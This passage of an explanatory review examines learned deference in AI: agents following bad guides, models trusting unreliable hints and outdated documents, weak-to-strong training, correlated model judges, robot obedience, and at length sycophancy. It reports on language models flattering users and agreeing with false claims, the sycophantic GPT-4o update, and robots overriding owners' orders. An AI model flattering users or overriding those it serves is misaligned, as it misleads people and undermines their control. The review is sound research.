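Barfuss and colleagues also found that learning slowed sharply near the points where the best strategy changed, because the competing strategies earned almost the same reward. The agents had collected most of the available reward long before they settled on a strategy. An agent's training score can therefore be close to its final value before the agent has settled on when to copy.

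These agents learned to copy selectively because their leaders were often wrong during training. They copy when their own signal is weak, whatever the leader's record. If a leader suddenly started choosing wrongly every time, its partner would keep copying it after weak signals until further learning changed the strategy. The sphere-following agent would need a policy that can reassess its guide within a single episode, while its parameters stay fixed.

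### Is the anti-expert a fair test?

An obvious objection is that the test is artificial. The agent had never met a bad guide, and the anti-expert is the worst guide possible. Following was also a reasonable policy for an agent that could not find the order alone. If each of a guide's steps is right with probability q, following it earns about

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

points per sphere, while standing still earns nothing. Following is therefore worthwhile as long as the guide is right more than half the time. Most real guides probably are, and the agent's tolerance of noisy movement suggests that it would handle many ordinary imperfections well.

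The objection is a good reason not to treat the result as an estimate of how often learned deference fails. The tests cover only one agent design and one kind of navigation task, and Shah and colleagues say that little can be learned from their examples about how likely such failures are in practice. But they did not build this agent to fail, since the flaw was already present after another team had trained it for a different purpose with a correct reward.

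The test also shows that an agent won't necessarily use available feedback to correct its guide. This agent received every penalty as an input and still followed the guide. It lacked training in which a penalty meant that the guide was wrong. The usual measure of success, CT, would not have revealed the problem. It compares the agent with a demonstrator who knows the right order, so an agent that never checks its guide can still get a perfect score.

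## Which changes between training and use turn deference into error?

The sphere-following agent failed because its guide went wrong, but deference can also fail when the source doesn't change. If following and finding out alone take the same effort, then under the threshold rule a learner should follow whenever the source's reliability, r, is higher than the learner's own, s. A fixed habit of following therefore becomes a mistake once r is below s. This can happen because the source gets worse, falls behind a changing world, or turns out to be one opinion repeated several times, or because the learner improves. Losing feedback doesn't directly change r or s, but it keeps the learner from noticing that they have changed.

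### The source gets worse or its aims diverge

Suppose a learner is right 70% of the time alone and trains with a source that is right 90% of the time. Always following the source raises the learner's accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the source's accuracy then falls to 50%, a learner that still always follows does 20 points worse than it would alone. If the source shifts between these two levels and the learner can't tell which one applies, it should follow only if the source is at 90% more than half the time. If the two levels are equally common, a learner that can tell them apart averages 80% by following the source when it is at 90% and working alone when it is at 50%.

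A hostile source can do more harm than an ignorant one. On yes-or-no questions, a source whose beliefs are right 90% of the time, but which always states the opposite of what it believes, gives the right answer only 10% of the time. A learner that knew this could be right 90% of the time by reversing each answer.

Language models ought to find this easier when the prompt says how reliable the source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on four-option questions. The prompt said that a predictor favoured a particular option and gave the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule says that its hint should multiply the odds of that option by

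3r / (1 − r).

At 25% accuracy the predictor is only guessing, so the odds of the suggested option should stay the same, and below 25% they should fall. Both models moved towards the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

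Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds of the suggested option by a factor of about 1.55, which would move an option from 25% to 34%. Both models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, but they did not treat a bad source's suggestion as evidence against the suggested option.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Models also differ in how much they respond to a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemma responded more to stated reliability, especially at 90%, while Qwen accepted wrong hints at similar rates whether the source was described as 20%, 50% or 90% accurate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that more credible sources had more influence.

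Guo and colleagues show how training could produce an indiscriminate response. They trained a small network on hints from two sources, one informative and one not, and then rewarded it equally for following either. The uninformative source gained substantial influence, though the informative one kept more. They did not have the training records for Qwen and Gemma, so it is unknown whether those models acquired their habits this way.

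### The learner outgrows the source

If the source stays at 90% accuracy while the learner's own accuracy rises from 70% to 97%, a learner that always follows the source still scores 90%. Following used to raise its score by 20 points, but now lowers it by 7. Because the score stays flat while the learner's ability improves, anyone who looks only at the score will see no reason to change the habit.

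Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem in which the deference happens during training. They had a weak language model label examples and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. A student that learned to reproduce the labels perfectly would be no better than its supervisor. They measured how far the student got beyond this with the performance gap recovered:

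(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. When a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. But students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

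The students did copy mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, the student must have copied at least 15 of the 30 mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit.

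Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is encouraging, but human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's because, as they point out, future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave.

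Later theory helps explain why students inherit only some of their supervisors' mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed a simple class of learners and found that a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, so a supervisor's accuracy does not fully predict how much harm its mistakes will do. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that training the student for too long makes it overfit to the weak labels.

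A strong student can lose its advantage over its weak supervisors if the data also shifts. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain training on weak labels often left the student performing worse than its supervisors on shifted data. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on such data.

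The largest recovery so far came from AI agents looking for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat preference task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in another five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the true answers. The result therefore shows that good methods exist for these tasks, but not that anyone could have found them without such scores.

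### The world changes faster than the source's knowledge

In the earlier example of Rogers's model, the environment changed in one generation out of ten, 56% of the population copied, and everyone earned 0.8 on average. Suppose the environment starts to change in three generations out of ten, while the share of copiers stays the same. The copiers' accuracy falls from 80% to about 62% after one generation and 55% after two, and then settles at about 51%. The population's average payoff becomes

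0.56 × 0.51 + 0.44 × 0.80 ≈ 0.64,

compared with 0.8 if nobody copied. More careful copying would not be enough to fix this. Even someone who copied only individual learners would be right just 70% of the time, because three discoveries in ten would already be out of date.

If sources go out of date faster than they did in training, an AI system with fixed parameters may keep relying on them. In an evolving population facing a similar change, selection would gradually remove the individuals who copy.

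Retrieval is a common case, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt, often to supply knowledge the model lacks. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested what happens when the documents are more outdated than the model. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a forty-year doctrine of judicial deference to federal agencies. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly without retrieval and added a genuine document that supported the old answer.

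The outdated document led Llama to abandon 30% of its correct answers and Qwen to abandon 37%. With a prompt to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, failed 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly. By design, these questions could reveal only harm from retrieval, so the figures don't show that models would do better without it. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, which is usually what a user wants. But in *HoH* (2025), another benchmark, retrieving only outdated information was worse than retrieving nothing relevant.

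Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could tell when a document had expired. They changed only the date of the question, so that the same advice was valid in one version and obsolete in the other. The dates alone made little difference. This is partly reasonable, because most old documents are still correct and a date doesn't show that anyone has withdrawn the advice. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. Both models could apply an expiry date but, unlike the winner of the copying tournament, they rarely became more cautious just because information was old.

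### The sources stop being independent

A majority can be much more reliable than its members. If five sources answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, at least three of them are right with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Suppose five sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but if all five repeat the same source, it is right only 70% of the time. A learner that is right 80% of the time alone should therefore follow the majority when the sources are independent and ignore it when they are copies. But it may not be able to tell the two cases apart, because each source's individual record is the same in both.

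Unanimity is even more misleading. When five independent sources agree, they are right almost 99% of the time, assuming yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Five copies of one source always agree, but they are right only 70% of the time. A policy that learned in training to rely on unanimous advice would be badly overconfident if all its advisers later ran on the same model.

Different models' errors are not fully independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of the excess is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they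 came from different companies and had different designs, so switching to more accurate advisers can make the advisers' errors less independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what this does to a panel of nine models from seven families. The calculation uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

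Here φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. It was 0.39 on the main task, which was to judge how one sentence relates to another, so nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, almost the same as its best member alone. If the errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Its unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time.

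The correct label in this test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Part of the shared error may therefore be a shared reading that differs from the human one. Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed on each item, but that disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived the limit for a very large majority of equally good, equally correlated judges. Its accuracy is

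Φ[Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ],

where p is the accuracy of one judge, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores behind the judges' votes. In tests on four kinds of yes-or-no task, ρ averaged about 0.6 for open models from different families. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the formula gives a limit of about 75%, well below what five independent judges achieve. Asking one model several times helped even less. The correlation was then typically close to 1, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single answer.

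### The feedback disappears

A learner can recover from any of these changes if it finds out soon enough that following has stopped working. In the first example, the learner might start out 99% sure that its source is still right 90% of the time, with a 1% chance that the source's accuracy has dropped to 50%. Each wrong answer from the source then multiplies the odds of a drop by 5, and each right answer by 0.56. The learner should stop following once a drop is more likely than not.

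If the source has got worse, the learner reaches this point after about ten checked answers on average, and gets about two more questions wrong than it would have alone. If it can check only one answer in ten, it needs about a hundred answers, and the extra errors rise to about twenty. If it can't check any, it never stops deferring.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) tested a similar kind of updating in language models. An agent estimates each adviser's reliability and revises the estimate after learning the right answer. As six advisers received more misleading information and became less accurate, the agent's estimates of their reliability also fell, though they did not exactly match the advisers' true accuracy. Each revision closes a fraction v/(1 + v) of the gap between the expected and actual result, where v is the agent's remaining uncertainty. This is half of the gap when v is 1, but only 9% when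 v is 0.1. An agent that has become certain of an adviser after a long good record would therefore be slow to revise its estimate when that adviser fails, unless something makes it uncertain again.

People also keep relying on bad advice. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model still persuaded people who were unsure of their answers 61% of the time. In the final trials of two other experiments, which gave no feedback, models changed people's minds 89% of the time when they were initially unsure and 44% when they were initially confident. The experiments differed in other ways, so the gap between 61% and 89% may not be due to feedback alone. Trust in the models started high and fell with bad experience, which makes feedback especially important.

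Comparing sources with one another cannot fully replace checking them against the truth. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds in which two supervisors give exactly the same labels but the correct answers differ. The student should give five-eighths of the weight to the first supervisor in one world and to the second in the other. It can learn which world it is in from some correct labels, but not from any amount of unlabelled data.

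In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, using the true answers to decide when to stop training raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over using the supervisor's weak labels to decide.

Feedback also has to change what the learner does, which the penalties failed to do for the sphere-following agent.

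### When overriding the source is worse

These examples might suggest that an AI system should stop following as soon as it judges itself more reliable than its source. But that judgement can be wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a robot whose owner gives it orders. The robot wants to satisfy the owner's preferences, which it has to infer from the orders. The owner knows these preferences but sometimes orders the wrong thing, choosing action a with probability proportional to

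exp[Q(a) / β].

Q(a) is the true value of action a to the owner, and β measures how error-prone the owner is. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and β is 2. The owner then orders the best action about half the time, and a robot that always obeys achieves an average value of about 1.3. A robot that knew the owner's preferences could achieve 2.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as its expected gain over obeying its owner. They proved that, if the robot's model of the owner is correct, the best policy never does worse than obedience and does better whenever the owner makes mistakes. In the long run, a robot following this policy obeys only the orders that are right. An owner who makes more mistakes leaves more room for improvement but gives noisier evidence, so the robot learns more slowly.

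The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. A delivery robot might represent routes only by their length. Its owner usually orders the short route, so the robot infers that shorter is better. On one day in ten, ice makes the short route dangerous, and the owner orders the long one. The robot cannot represent ice, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes the short route. The owner also orders the long route by mistake on one ordinary day in ten. Obeying that mistake makes the delivery worth 1 less, while taking the icy route makes it worth 5 less. On average, overriding the owner gains 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 a day by correcting mistakes and loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 a day by taking the icy route. The robot would do better to obey, even though its owner makes mistakes almost as often as there is ice.

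Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

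They also proposed a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether it can find preferences that would make that order the best choice. With a good model, it nearly always can. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

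Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should lean toward obedience while their models are unreliable, but should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. This advice depends on the owner knowing the goal and sharing it. It would not protect a robot from a source with hostile aims, and a check that ends after ten orders would miss an owner whose orders got worse later.

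## Why do language models agree with users who are wrong?

Language models agree with mistaken users at least partly because people tend to rate agreement highly, and training a model to earn high ratings can strengthen any tendency to agree it already has. To that extent, the fault lies in the reward. A model could also have learned from accurate feedback to take users at their word, since doing so is usually sensible, and then extended the habit to users who are wrong. This would resemble the failure of the sphere-following agent, whose reward was correct.

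### Kinds of sycophancy

Factual sycophancy is agreeing with a user's false claim. Researchers can test for it by suggesting a wrong answer in the question, or by replying "Are you sure?" to a model's correct answer and counting how often it switches to a wrong one.

Feedback sycophancy is praise that a user's work doesn't deserve. A simple test is to ask a model for its opinion of the same poem twice, once with a hint that the user likes it. If the opinion is more favorable with the hint, the user's preference has influenced it.

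Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of a user's conduct, feelings or self-image, such as telling someone they handled a quarrel well when most people would say they didn't. Because there is often no correct answer in such cases, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of 11 models with those of people. On requests for general advice, the models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of cases (22% for people), avoided giving direct guidance in 84% (21% for people) and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% (60% for people).

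These gaps might only mean that models have different manners or moral standards from the Reddit users who wrote many of the human answers. To check, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had decided that the person telling the story was not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. When the models had to give only a verdict, they cleared both parties in 48% of cases, so in those cases the verdict depended on who was asking.

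A model can do well on one sycophancy test and badly on another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that a benchmark of factual challenges ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranked it the least. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 studied open agreement with checkable errors, and only one studied subtler deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering standards. About 94% of the 106 experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether softened criticism or a reassuring tone counts.

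Readers don't dislike every sign of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how sycophantic a reply seems to readers. One component, excitement, was associated with a good impression of the AI system, while another, obsequiousness, was not.

### How much do current models defer?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites studies, including Perez and colleagues (2022), in which sycophancy in language models tended to increase with model size and often grew stronger after training on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a possible reason. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

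Counting changed answers misses some deference, because a model can keep its answer but sound more or less sure of it. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's stated confidence follows the user's. They collected 349 factual claims, for instance that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression by more than a certain amount. For each claim, AI models wrote 32 prompts with attitudes from sceptical to convinced, while avoiding new evidence. Two AI judges then rated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim, by estimating what the speaker would consider a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.

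This gives a probability v for the prompt and c for the reply. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

log[c / (1 − c)] = a + d log[v / (1 − v)],

where a reflects how plausible the model finds the claim in general and d is how much its stated belief moves with the user's. The Pander Score is 100 times the average of d. Suppose a model expresses 50% confidence in a claim when the user seems undecided. With a score of 28, its confidence rises to about 65% if the user seems 90% sure that the claim is true, and falls to about 35% if the user seems 90% sure that it's false. With a score of 70, it moves to 82% or 18%.

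Botas and colleagues tested 18 models. These are scores for some of the developers' flagship models in August 2026:

| Model | In conversation | When the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

In ordinary conversation, the best models' answers about these claims now hardly change with the user's opinion. But all 18 models deferred more when the user gave them a task that assumed the claim was true. Accepting a premise is often harmless, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. In their example, a doctor writes that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. A model can write such a report and still point out the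 doubtful premise. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. Replacing the judges did not reverse any clear difference between models, but on tasks, one judge used alone gave scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other. The test is in English and uses single messages, so it doesn't measure whether a model gives way after repeated pressure. Because the prompts contain no new evidence, a model that never changed its position on anything would score perfectly.

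### Being receptive without deferring

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that common measures of social sycophancy confuse deference with receptiveness, or showing that one has understood and considered another person's view. A receptive adviser may acknowledge a user's frustration and still say the user was wrong.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong, making the comments more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, yet the rewrites scored much more sycophantic on four existing indicators, including three from *ELEPHANT*. In a separate experiment, 200 participants rated receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites. A model trained to score low on these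 indicators could therefore become harsher without becoming more independent.

To measure deference itself, Isley and colleagues described each conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once neutrally in the third person, and checked whether the model blamed the user less in the user's version. A score of 0.5 means the change of perspective made no difference on balance. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

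This looks much better than the 48% of conflicts in which models cleared both parties, but the two tests are hard to compare. *ELEPHANT* used older models and told the story from the opponent's side. A neutral retelling of the user's account may still contain only the facts the user chose to mention. Independence in moral conflicts is also weak evidence of independence on factual claims, where Gemini 3.7 Flash had one of the higher Pander Scores.

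Tone and judgement can still affect each other. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56. When it wrote its own answer first and then revised the tone, the score was 0.48.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of this compromise has a simple form. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward, the optimized policy is

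π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp[β r(x, y)] / Z(x).

Here β is the strength of optimization, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its reward, and a larger β makes these changes bigger.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1.0 and correction earns 0.5. With β = 2, the probability of agreement becomes

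0.3e² / (0.3e² + 0.7e¹) ≈ 0.54.

A model that usually corrected the user now usually agrees, even though correction still received half as much reward as agreement. At β = 5, it agrees 84% of the time. Swapping the rewards reduces agreement to about 14% at β = 2. The same optimization can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which response receives more reward.

The effect of optimization also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. With the original rewards and β = 2, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would agree less than 3% of the time after optimization. Optimization adds little agreement when a model is already confident enough to disagree with the user.

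Responses of each kind receive a range of rewards, so agreement increases when the average of exp(βr) is higher among agreeing responses than among corrections. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. This average gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses receive 0 and the tenth, perhaps an especially charming one, receives 3. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.3 for agreement. With weak optimization (β = 0.5), agreement falls from 30% to 26%. But with β = 2 it rises to about 71%, because the model has learned to give the rare charming response. Comparing average rewards could therefore miss the problem.

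Agreement can also increase without further training. Some systems generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward. If agreeing responses always score higher, a system that chooses from four responses will return an agreeing one about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) when the model agrees in 30% of its responses.

### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Reward models are usually trained so that the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log odds that people prefer the first over the second. The reward advantage of 0.5 in the example above means raters choose agreement over correction about 62% of the time. A modest bias among raters is therefore enough to turn a model that usually corrects users into one that usually agrees with them.

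This advantage comes only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction, and strong preferences affect it more than weak ones. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, so the reward model gives corrections a higher average reward.

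Raters might prefer agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when a chatbot's users give feedback. The experiment by Isley and colleagues suggests that raters may also be responding to tone. If people like a receptive tone, and agreeing answers more often have one, a reward model could learn to favour agreement itself.

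Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar across three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

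A separate model generated several responses to each prompt, and only the one with the highest reward was kept. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy when the reward favoured agreement and reduced it when the reward favoured correction. One model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

These results support the theory, but the 30–40% figure is uncertain. The researchers produced the two sets of responses by telling a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The agreeing responses may therefore also have been more encouraging or assertive, which the experiment did not control for. The reward models were also small compared with those that leading developers probably use.

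### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

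The amplification model shows how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose correction scores 0.3 higher than agreement on the main signal, but agreement scores 0.5 higher on users' ratings. If users' ratings have half the weight of the main signal, correction still leads by 0.05. If they have equal weight, agreement leads by 0.2, and further optimization makes the model more agreeable. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI did not publish the weights or test how much each change contributed to the failure.

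Before the release, a few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released the model. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the release decision could not reliably catch an error in the training.

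By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users seem to like the model.

### What agreement does to users

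People can like sycophantic advice even when it makes them less willing to admit fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict.

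The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes two of the experiments in detail. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault. They then read either a sycophantic AI response that supported them or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. Those who read the sycophantic response rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 1.5 points less willing to make amends. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were smaller, at about 1 point for being in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

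The experiments measured what people said they would do, and participants in the second one had recalled fairly minor conflicts. In the first experiment, the alternative response told people they were wrong. This criticism may have made them more willing to apologize, so it is hard to tell how much harm the flattery did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a neutral model that presents several perspectives without taking a side. It also examines how sycophantic AI affects people's experience of dealing with one another over time.

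An AI system can mislead people without stating anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and received further examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people would guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two. An example like 8-10-12 fits both rules and seems to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 shows that the guess is too narrow.

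| How the chatbot chose examples or replied | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic agreement, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Examples that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. Praise does not seem to have been the main problem, since the chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic did no worse than the default. People learned most when the examples did not depend on their guesses.

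Batista and Griffiths show that a chatbot that draws its examples from a user's own guess would mislead even a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the examples come from the true rule. Each example makes the guess seem more likely without providing any evidence for it. This resembles the problem of sources that repeat one another, because the chatbot's apparent confirmation only repeats the user's opinion.

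### A faulty reward or an overextended rule?

If the reward favours agreement even with users who are wrong, sycophancy is not goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback. The reward model may accurately reflect what people like. The mistake would then be to treat what people like as a measure of what is true or good for them.

There is good evidence that rewards at least sometimes favour agreement. Public reward models score agreement higher on a substantial minority of factual prompts, and *ELEPHANT* found that datasets used for preference training reward social sycophancy. GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic after an update in which OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward, although the update changed other things too.

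A faulty reward may not fully explain this agreement. For most prompts in the experiment by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, the reward favoured correction. Their formula treats each prompt separately, but real models use the same parameters for every prompt. A model could therefore learn to agree where the reward favours agreement and then also agree where it doesn't, which the formula cannot describe.

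A language model could learn to agree with users even from a perfectly accurate reward, if nearly all the users who stated a belief during training were right. It would have few examples to learn when to disagree from, so it might keep agreeing with users who are often wrong. This would be misgeneralized deference, much like following an expert who had always been right but is now wrong.

The study of in-context updating by Shapira and colleagues supports the idea that agreeing with users is part of a broader habit, since models also accept false claims from other sources. It also tested whether models were trying to please the user. Four leading models answered factual questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The prompt said either that the user would see the model's answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's suggestion had about the same influence in both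 conditions.

In the same study, researchers looked for a shared mechanism inside two smaller open models. They found 1,000 parameters that supported factual sycophancy, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also became less likely to accept information from experts, reference works and tools, even when it would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the parameters it found were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with new examples of sycophancy.

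This is evidence that factual sycophancy involves a general habit of using information in the prompt, but it doesn't show where the excessive weight on users' opinions came from. Biased ratings could have strengthened a mechanism the model already used for other things. The test with the independent grader can't rule out this explanation either. If raters or reward models judged every answer in training, training would have done little to make the model behave differently when the user couldn't see the answer. A habit learned because it earned approval could therefore continue when no approval is available.

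The explanation may also differ between kinds of sycophancy. Removing the parameters behind factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validation of users' feelings and moral views. A faulty reward seems the more likely cause of social sycophancy, since people give higher ratings to advice that takes their side. Both explanations remain plausible for agreement with users' factual errors.

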